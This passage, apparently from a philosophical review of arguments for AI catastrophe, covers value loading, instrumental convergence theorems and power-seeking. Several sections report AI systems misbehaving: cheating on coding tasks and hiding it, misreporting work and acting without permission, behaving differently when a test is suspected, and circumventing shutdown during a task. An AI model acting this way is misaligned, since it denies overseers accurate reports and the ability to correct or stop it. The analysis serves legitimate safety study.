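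Thorstad accepts that rewards can go badly wrong when designers have to reduce what they want to a simple formula. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand instructions so poorly that it needed one. He thinks goal misgeneralization also becomes less likely, and less extreme, as systems learn from a wider range of situations. A language model can explain why it is foolish to hoard keys and ignore the chests they open, a mistake that a much simpler program made in a well-known experiment. He says no known case of misgeneralization comes close to the severity that the argument for catastrophe requires.

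Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about language agents, programs that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file and use a language model to work out what to do next. One experiment put language agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the others to vote for him. Someone who wants an agent like this to win a boat race can write "Try to win the race" instead of awarding points for targets. People can also read the agent's plans and stop it if they don't like them.

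To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four of Carlsmith's estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold and that somebody builds AGI:

- There is a 0.4 chance that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones.
- There is a 0.65 chance that some systems then seek power.
- There is a 0.4 chance that this permanently disempowers humanity.
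- There is a 0.95 chance that this counts as an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the figures gives about 10%. If language agents make the first and third figures ten times smaller and halve the second, the result falls to about 0.05%. If they only halve the first and third and reduce the second by a quarter, it is about 1.9%, nearly 40 times higher. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer both results as illustrations, and their argument supports the direction of the change much better than its size.

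They also consider the worry that the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. A future model asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, for example, could produce a plan that secretly served another purpose. They find this unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its answers are controlling an agent. That reply was reasonable for the agents of 2023, but it is much less convincing now. Developers build models specifically to carry out long tasks on their own, and some of these models show considerable awareness of their situation, including whether they may be undergoing a test.

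### Understanding a value and having it

Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon that a machine could reason well about ethics and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that today's models already show a hint of this. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they discuss long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people's delusions. It did this against its makers' wishes, even though it readily answers that such behavior is harmful when asked about it in the abstract.

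Yudkowsky and Soares offer two explanations. ChatGPT may have trouble using what it knows when it is six hours into a conversation, or its training may have given it other goals, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. Only the second would be a failure of value loading, and they admit that they can't tell which is correct. They also describe a user who caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, cheating on programming tasks. It apologized, then went back to cheating in ways that were harder to spot. Ignorance is hard to accept as the explanation, since the model could describe what it had done wrong.

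The same difficulty affects Thorstad's test with GPT-4o. The model's answer is good evidence that it can identify what people would consider right. But OpenAI trained it to give answers people approve of, so we would expect the same answer whether or not it would act that way with real power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with asking a model to play a grizzled sea captain, which doesn't make the model a sea captain.

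Still, this understanding largely answers Bostrom's point that nobody can write code that measures human flourishing, because developers can now refer to the concept in plain English. It may also make the remaining task easier, because training that rewards considerate behavior can draw on what the model has already learned about consideration. The program in the world of apples and shields had no such knowledge. So Thorstad has weakened the case for expecting failure, even though a model's answer about tumors can't show that value loading has succeeded.

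The cheating and the encouragement of delusions also show only that training often fails to produce the intended behavior. They don't establish the kind of failure the selection premise requires, since a system that cheats to pass a test may have no wish to remove people from power. *Alignment will happen by default* describes today's models as really nice and somewhat naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old, and a model like that might still cheat.

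### How exact success has to be

If any difference between an AI's goals and the intended ones counts as failure, value loading will almost certainly fail. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is technically misaligned but hardly frightening. He contrasts it with a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of taking control away from people. He calls this "catastrophic underweighting" and asks why we should expect anything so extreme.

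The kind of error matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the makers want an AI to assign 1 unit of value to each cup of green tea people drink, and 1,000 units to people remaining in control. Suppose the AI also has a plan for taking over the world that would lead people to drink 10 more cups.

| AI | Value of 10 more cups | Value lost if people lose control | Does it take over? |
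|---|---|---|---|
| Has the intended values | 10 | 1,000 | No |
| Overvalues tea by 5% | 10.5 | 1,000 | No |
| Undervalues human control | 10 | 5 | Yes |

A small error in one value is dangerous only when the alternatives are nearly equal. The 5% error would change the AI's decision only if the takeover produced between 953 and 1,000 extra cups. Below that range, both the AI with the intended values and the one that overvalues tea would leave people in control. Above it, both would take over, which would mean the makers had chosen the wrong values.

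The example also shows a weakness in the selection premise. An AI that likes people to drink tea could get more of them to do so if it were in charge, so its goal conflicts with human control in the repaired argument's sense. Almost any goal that isn't about human control itself will conflict with it in this weak sense. This makes the premise easy to defend but not very informative, because the AI may have other values that outweigh the conflict. Catastrophe is likely only if the conflicting goals outweigh the AI's concern for human control.

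Yudkowsky and Soares find partial success much less reassuring. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It might repeat the same "best" day for people forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers skilled enough to load all the other values could probably avoid it. They use the example to show that leaving out one value entirely can ruin the result even if all the rest are correct. The AI in the tea example also makes only one mistake, which is caring too little about human control.

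They apply the same reasoning to an AI that cares about people a little. Suppose it devotes a billionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them. They use these examples to illustrate how many ways there are to care about people badly, and conclude that caring about them well is a narrow target.

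This reasoning is strongest for an AI that nobody can correct and that pushes its preferences as far as it can. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that even minor flaws might be a problem in such a system, but denies that developers need to build one. Developers need systems that behave safely at the levels of ability those systems have, especially the intermediate levels at which AI could help with safety research. A system that does limited tasks and lets people correct it could have many odd preferences without causing a catastrophe.

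Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has to list every human value and weight each one correctly. They think developers could in principle build an AI that wants to do what people mean, and they consider it even more important that the AI accept correction. They doubt that present methods can reliably produce either trait, or that an AI would stay willing to be corrected as it became more capable. So the dispute is partly about what developers should aim for. The more developers can rely on correcting the AI later, the less exact their first attempt has to be.

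An AI that always obeys has a different drawback, which is that people could misuse it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that whoever controlled an obedient AI more capable than humanity could use it to dominate everyone else. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse easier.

### What developers found in 2026

What a model does with a real task and real tools is better evidence about its goals than what it writes about ethics. Developers now publish many such results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Six days later, it revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI identified which tests it had designed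 after training the model, which is useful because a model may do well on a test only because the test resembles its training. It also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time it is used, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But if customers use the model a million times a day, that rate would still allow up to 300 failures daily. The calculation also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the model.

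*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review of the system card, welcomes several improvements, including safer behavior than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. But the reviewer strongly objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from scores on everyday tasks, and criticizes Anthropic for doing the same. The objection is sound, because a low error rate on office work shows that the model does such work well, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the chance to gain power.

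Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

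This episode counts against the hope that alignment will improve automatically as models become more capable, since a more capable model was less honest. But it also shows that a company's tests can find such a problem before release, and that the company may act on it even if that means canceling a major product. The faults were much milder than a desire to disempower humanity, though a tendency to exceed one's permission is closer to what the selection premise describes than a fondness for green tea is.

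Good test results are harder to trust if a model can recognize a test. In its revised system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises reading the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. OpenAI also updated a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded.

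As a hypothetical example of how this could affect the results, suppose two models each go through 1,000 test scenarios, and in 960 of them each model suspects it is being tested.

| Model | Misbehaves when it suspects a test | Misbehaves when it doesn't | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 of 960 | 1 of 40 | 3% |
| B | 10 of 960 | 20 of 40 | 3% |

The two models have the same overall rate, but model B would misbehave about half the time when it didn't suspect a test. A developer who looks only at the last column can't tell the models apart. Looking separately at the 40 scenarios would help, though 40 is a small sample, and a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

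A model that often suspects a test need not resemble model B. It may consider the possibility without being convinced, and even if convinced, it may behave as it otherwise would. But frequent suspicion weakens the evidence from good behavior, because a well-intentioned model and one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched would both behave well in a test they suspected. Bad behavior in tests remains informative, although some of it may come from a model that takes the scenario for a game.

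### From today's models to a superintelligence

The 2026 results suggest that developers of today's systems usually get roughly the behavior they want. A new model may be safer than the one before it, as GPT-6 Astra was, or worse in some respects, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. These results don't fit well with the idea that training produces goals more or less at random, or with the idea that value loading is a solved problem.

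How much of this will hold for a superintelligence depends on how much of its work people can still check. Current training relies on people judging what a model has done. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They concluded that the techniques of the time would not scale to superintelligence and that new breakthroughs were needed. If judges can't tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound, they may reward the wrong one, as the people watching the ball did.

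Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence might not resemble today's models at all. A new training method could replace the present ones, or AI systems might redesign themselves or build their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a reason not to rely on good news from current models, but it applies to bad news as well. If lessons from today's systems don't carry over, then neither their politeness nor their cheating on programming tasks is good evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

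No test can fully show what a model would do if it were in a position to take over the world. No current model has been in that position, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well until it was. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as a model acting differently when it suspects a test, or faults that become more serious as models become more capable. They could also try to read a model's goals from its internal workings, although Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

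Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that it would be difficult to give sensible instructions to a mind far beyond our own, even one that wanted to follow them. He observes that people have a decent sense of what success would look like for today's systems. If he is right about superintelligence, "the intended goal" may itself be unclear, and developers would have trouble telling whether they had achieved it.

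To estimate how likely value loading is to fail, a reader should therefore separately estimate how often present methods lead to severe failures and how likely those methods are to keep working. Suppose the chance of a severe failure is 0.1 if the methods keep working and 0.7 if they don't, and both cases are equally likely. The overall chance is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.7), or 0.4. If better results from new models reduced the 0.1 to zero, the total would fall only to 0.35. To bring it much lower, developers would need evidence that their methods still work on systems whose output people can no longer check for themselves.

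## Test whether arbitrary goals lead an agent to seek power

The pursuit premise says that an AI with a dangerous goal will choose to seek resources and power. It assumes that the AI will try to get what would be useful to it. Several philosophers doubt that assumption, and others have tried to replace it with proofs about agents with random goals.

### The costs and risks of trying

Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what the agent would give up by trying, how likely it is to succeed, what would happen if it failed, and what else it could do. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard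 resources first, because hoarding would delay the delivery.

An agent may not seek power even if having it would help achieve its goal. In an invented example, an AI has a 0.90 chance of achieving its goal with the computers it already has. If it controlled all the world's computers, the chance would be 0.99. But if it tries to take them and fails, people will switch it off, and the chance will drop to zero.

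| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance of achieving the goal if it tries | Chance if it doesn't try | Should it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.79 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 | 0.90 | Yes |

The extra computers are equally useful in both rows. The AI should try to take them only if its chance of success is above about 0.91.

Gallow thinks people overlook this when they say that an AI "will be incentivized" to get resources. The phrase can mean that having them would be valuable, which is easy to defend, or that trying to get them would be rational, which is the claim the argument for catastrophe depends on.

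Some people have told Gallow in conversation that the costs of getting resources would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. That is a good reply about costs, but it doesn't address the risk of failure. Greater ability makes an attempt to get resources more likely to succeed, whatever the agent wants, and in the table this alone changes the answer. A superintelligence with a decisive lead would find such attempts worthwhile more often than a weaker AI with the same goal.

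### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's definition also does not specify the baseline against which resources "increase the chances" of achieving a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have developed do not support Bostrom's conclusion.

Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in contrast with some particular alternative, after finding problems with three fixed comparisons. The most obvious of these compares the action with doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton if he does nothing, and will lose it if he does anything at all, such as asking about his application. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

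Bostrom's claim then divides into several, depending on what extreme resources are compared with. Getting extreme resources *rather than none* would promote almost any goal, but an AI will rarely have only those two options. It would be dangerous for an AI to seek extreme resources *rather than moderate ones*, but doing so doesn't promote every goal. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum right now needs one dollar, not a million, and a person who wants to be middle-class would be further from that goal with a million. Sharadin compares Bostrom's argument with a warning about a man named Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, cooking and eating people would serve his goals better than cooking and eating poison, but this matters only if he is likely to face that choice.

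The gum example weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. A million dollars might get someone the gum even if the shop had just closed, and an AI that maximized expected utility and cared about nothing else would count this tiny improvement, like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. Sharadin's point about trying to get the money is stronger, because anyone who went off to earn a million dollars would not have the gum right now. He similarly argues that for open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, *having* extreme resources may help more than having moderate ones, but *trying* to get them is harder and can fail in more devastating ways.

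Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world with 99% of them counted matches better than one with 50%. Building a power station counts no sand, so it wouldn't promote the goal. This seems a poor guide to behavior, because people who want to drive to the coast often fill the car with fuel first, which brings them no closer. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually add that raising the probability of success also counts, and then they have to specify a comparison again.

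### An agent with random desires

Perhaps most goals would favor seeking power once an agent had weighed the costs. Gallow investigates this with a model of a superintelligent agent he calls Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He grants for the sake of argument that her desires are like a random sample of all possible ones, which real goals may not be. The model has four steps:

1. List every way the world might turn out, as far as Sia can tell. Gallow calls each of these a world, *W*.
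2. Give each world a number, *D*(*W*), for how well it would satisfy Sia. The function *D* represents her desires, and every way of assigning the numbers is a possible set of desires.
3. Choose the numbers at random. Sia is no more likely to do well in one world than in another, a number above the average is as likely as one equally far below it, and one world's number reveals nothing about another's.
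4. Work out the expected utility of each act open to her, using these numbers as the values of the possible outcomes. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

The worlds are detailed enough to include Sia's actions, so she can care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. For example, if she loves calculating digits of pi, she might dislike pausing to kill humanity and use its atoms as resources.

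Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing a power station or planting a garden. This is because each set of desires she could have has a mirror image, in which every world she liked more than average becomes one she likes less than average by the same amount. The mirror image reverses all her preferences, and Gallow's assumptions make it exactly as likely as the original.

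With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's favorite. If she knows exactly which world an act would produce, its expected utility is that world's number, which may be very high or very low. If the act could produce many worlds, its expected utility is an average, in which high and low numbers partly cancel. Similarly, one die shows a six once in six throws, but two dice average six only once in 36. An act that leaves less to chance is therefore more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest.

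Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability it gives to each world, adding the squares, and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, an even chance of two worlds scores about 0.71, and an even chance of four scores 0.5. If the values Sia assigns to worlds all come from the same bell-shaped distribution, a higher score makes an act more likely to be her favorite. *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, illustrates this with three acts that Sia chooses with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. If she had only two of them to choose from, she would be equally likely to choose either.

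He doubts that this tendency favors the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia can't easily predict what she would choose after becoming more intelligent, so improving her mind may leave more to chance. If she is very disruptive, keeping her alive may also make the future harder to predict than destroying her would.

Gallow also shows that if Sia has *n* acts to choose from, she picks each one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be her favorite, an act has to beat the *n* − 1 others. It has an even chance against each, and beating some of them doesn't make it less likely to beat the rest. This result is little reason for comfort or alarm, because the minimum applies to harmless and murderous acts alike and is already below one in a thousand with 11 acts.

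It is unrealistic to assume that an agent's number for one world is independent of its number for another. An agent that would love a world with a million paperclips would presumably love a world with a million and one about as much. The results about three or more acts depend on this assumption, but an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts even without it, as long as opposite sets of desires are equally likely.

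### Whole plans and first steps

Resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later, so looking at a single choice may not show whether an agent would seek them. Gallow also considers sequences of choices. In one game, Sia can take a prize each day or wait for the next day's prize, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she is equally likely to want any of them most, she waits on the first day with a probability of 9/10, because only one of the ten is available that day. More generally, Sia tends to choose options that leave her more choices later. This holds whether she commits to a complete plan at the start or decides afresh at each step while predicting what she will do afterwards.

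A reader of the draft thought that Gallow drew the wrong conclusion from his model. The reader imagined an agent that can either make a million small changes to the world or spend its first step improving its technology and make larger changes afterward. Any one plan that skips the improvement might be as likely to be better as worse than any one plan that starts with it, but nearly all the *best* plans could still start with it. Similarly, in the prize example, Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fifth as the reverse, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

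Gallow answered that more plans begin with the step that increases power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. The reader then suggested an example with no chance and a fixed number of available actions, and still expected most agents to improve their technology. The reader's main point is right. Even if complete plans are evenly matched, their first steps may not be equally likely, and the argument for catastrophe is about whether an AI would take such a step at all. But the reader did not prove what a random agent would do in the example.

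A tendency to seek more choices is also different from a tendency to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option, so a Sia with random goals who commits to a plan at the start will probably pull it.

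The model supports only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between *A* and *B*, but can first change her desires so that she will choose *B*. If she keeps her desires, she can get whichever she now prefers. Because she may also care about whether her desires change, she compares three possible results: keeping them and getting *A*, keeping them and getting *B*, and changing them and getting *B*. If she is equally likely to favor each of the three, she will keep her desires two times in three.

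There are exceptions. Gallow describes a Sia who wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it will make her want to press the right-hand one instead. The best way to satisfy her current desire then also changes it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, 2025) introduces a paper in which Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Gallow's result would be compatible with that, because an agent can tend to do something that rationality doesn't require.

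### Power as a wider range of options

Tarsney uses decision trees to defend a version of the convergence thesis. A decision tree shows an agent's choices and the chance events between them, with each path ending in an outcome. A plan for what to do at every choice gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

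Tarsney's agents, like Sia, maximize expected utility and have random goals, but he assumes less about how the goals arise. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

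He then distinguishes three grades of convergence, based on how a random agent chooses between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

The simplest way to have more power is to have all the same lotteries available plus some extra ones, which Tarsney calls inclusion. Suppose one door leads to outcome *o*₁, and another lets the agent choose between *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃. If the agent never values two outcomes equally, there is a 2/3 probability that its favorite is *o*₂ or *o*₃, in which case it takes the second door. There is a 1/3 probability that its favorite is *o*₁, in which case it picks a door at random because both offer *o*₁. The probability that it takes the second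 door is therefore 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 5/6.

Power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The larger set is never worse, and it is better for some goals, but an agent that wants only *o*₁ gains nothing from it. Some of the tendency to choose the larger set comes from random choices between equally good options. If the first door offered both *o*₁ and *o*₂, a random agent would take the second door with probability 2/3, but it would have a reason to do so only if it liked *o*₃ best, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise, it would not give up anything or take any risk to get the larger set.

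Interiority is a more demanding kind of power. The agent must be able to improve on everything the weaker position offers, whatever its goals are. Suppose the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. The stronger position lets the agent raise any one of them to 0.4, leaving the other two at 0.3 each. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three can do better by raising the probability of its favorite. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent, and every such agent would make some small sacrifice or take some small risk to gain it.

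Both definitions require the stronger position to offer everything the weaker one does. Tarsney relaxes this in a third definition, permuted inclusion, which ignores *which* outcomes an agent can bring about. Being able to choose *o*₂ or *o*₃ then gives more power than being stuck with *o*₁, and a random agent would take that choice two times in three. But the extra options don't always help, as Tarsney shows with this example:

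| Option | Probability of *o*₁ | Probability of *o*₂ | Probability of *o*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping *o*₁ and *o*₂ turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives more power under permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer *o*₁ to *o*₂ will go up, agents that prefer *o*₂ to *o*₁ will go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. Tarsney restores strict convergence with a fourth definition, which applies the interiority test after swapping outcomes.

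Gallow objected that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney grants that his first two results are fairly elementary, but answers that they also show when an agent would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

Tarsney adds that they cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival usually gives it more options. Free information can't shrink an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power are also covered if they help with every goal, though he calls this connection more tenuous.

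Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's example, being destroyed and surviving to do nothing can lead to the same outcome. Gallow counts Sia's choice as part of the outcome, so these are two different outcomes, and Sia might prefer the one in which she is destroyed. Tarsney's description is more natural for an AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist, while Gallow's allows for an AI that also cares about how it gets them.

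### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney admits that real options seldom meet the tests for inclusion or interiority, because almost every choice closes off something that another would leave open. He also proves that no better definition could fully solve the problem, because any ranking that covers every pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

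His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, for example, an agent in one position can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
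|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To know which position a random agent would probably choose, we need to know which kind is more common, and Tarsney's assumptions don't determine that. An AI in this situation might properly be described as seeking power, but we could not predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

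The problem would matter less if an AI had a chance of gaining nearly absolute power. With that power, the AI could bring about almost any outcome, so having it would rank above most alternatives.

### Two rooms and a way to shut down

The best-known theorem on this subject is about reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask whether worries about power-seeking only reflect a habit of treating machines like people. They study an agent that moves between a fixed set of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy brings more total reward. Later rewards may count for less, depending on a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

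A small environment illustrates the theorem. From its starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. After entering a room, it can't go back. Each room has two spots. In the right room, the agent can stay in either spot or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one spot and has to leave the other immediately.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the reward the agent could expect to collect from then on, averaged over the goals it might have:

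POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward under an optimal policy. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shut-down state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state gives. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers, because the agent can stay in whichever spot is better. For a patient agent, the left-hand room has a power of about 0.58, because the agent can't stay in one of the two spots and can be there only half the time, even if that spot is better.

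The theorem describes what happens when we swap the rewards between states, and it doesn't assume that rewards are random in this way. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, since the agent can follow the same paths there and some extra ones. So at least as many of the swapped versions make it optimal to go right as to go left. Similarly, at least as many make it optimal to go left as to shut down. For example, if shutting down brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0, the agent should shut down. But moving that reward to either spot in the right-hand room makes it optimal to go right.

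Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that patient agents would therefore tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources and leave others with less. Their theorem covers only optimal policies, and they expect future work to extend it to systems that learn.

### Thorstad's objections

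Thorstad objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems seeking enough power to disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown mainly helps answer people who say they could switch off an AI that was already seeking such power. An agent might also want power, in the sense used by Turner and colleagues, to help humanity, drink green tea or save whales.

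This is a sound objection to using the theorem alone as an argument for catastrophe. But the pursuit premise doesn't specify how much power the AI will seek, and resisting shutdown is one way to hold on to power. If the theorem applied to real systems, it would give some support to the pursuit premise but none to the extent premise.

Thorstad's next objection changes the two-room example by replacing the shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of both rooms, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If we ignore the left-hand room and give Dreamland 100 states, a patient agent with independent random rewards would choose Dreamland over the right-hand room 100 times in 102.

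If we accept this result, we could make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad finds it more natural that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But if so, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that an agent will avoid it, since a modeler could have drawn it as a hundred. The number of states, like the way possible goals are divided up, depends on how someone chooses to describe the situation.

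Finally, Thorstad asks what the swapped versions of a goal have to do with the agent that has the original. In the two-room environment, an agent that gets 3 for shutting down, 2 for each spot on the left and 1 for each spot on the right would shut down. Swapping the 3 with another reward could make it enter a room instead, but the agent acts on the rewards it has. Thorstad compares this with meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he has the values he has. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more criminal versions of him without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

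A defender could answer that we don't yet know an AI's values and are trying to predict them. Thorstad argues that even then, the swapped versions are a good guide only if the AI could easily have ended up with them, and an AI that learns from reasonably good training might be unlikely to.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner later tried to extend the theory. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), follows the theorem with a chapter on learned policies. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, he has also argued that trained systems do not optimize reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying his theorem to them.

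*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a 2023 extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent that has learned to behave optimally in training and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Because training never covered the new states, each reward function that favors shutdown has an equally likely counterpart that swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. A patient enough agent with the swapped rewards would carry on. The probability of shutdown is therefore at most about a half if there is one such state, and about one in ten if there are nine.

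Thorstad rejects the assumption because it implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. Most people who have never seen an albino snake would still leave an unattended one alone, because they have learned not to steal. Similarly, an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal albino ones. Today's models do generalize this way much of the time. But they don't always generalize as their makers hope, so Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion could hold for some systems even though their assumption is false.

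Experiments can test real systems without any assumption about swapped rewards. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction also gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

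Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when told *how* to let it happen. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the original result, and notes that nothing in the task would have caused serious harm.

The experiment still provides some evidence for the pursuit premise. Nobody told the models to survive, but several of them avoided shutdown while they had a task to finish, as Omohundro predicted his chess robot would. The effect of the later instructions is evidence against the premise. A model whose only goal was to finish its math problems would have had no reason to obey them. Most of these models evidently gave weight to the user's wishes as well, and an agent with several goals may not act as it would if it had only one of them.

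### What the two sides accept

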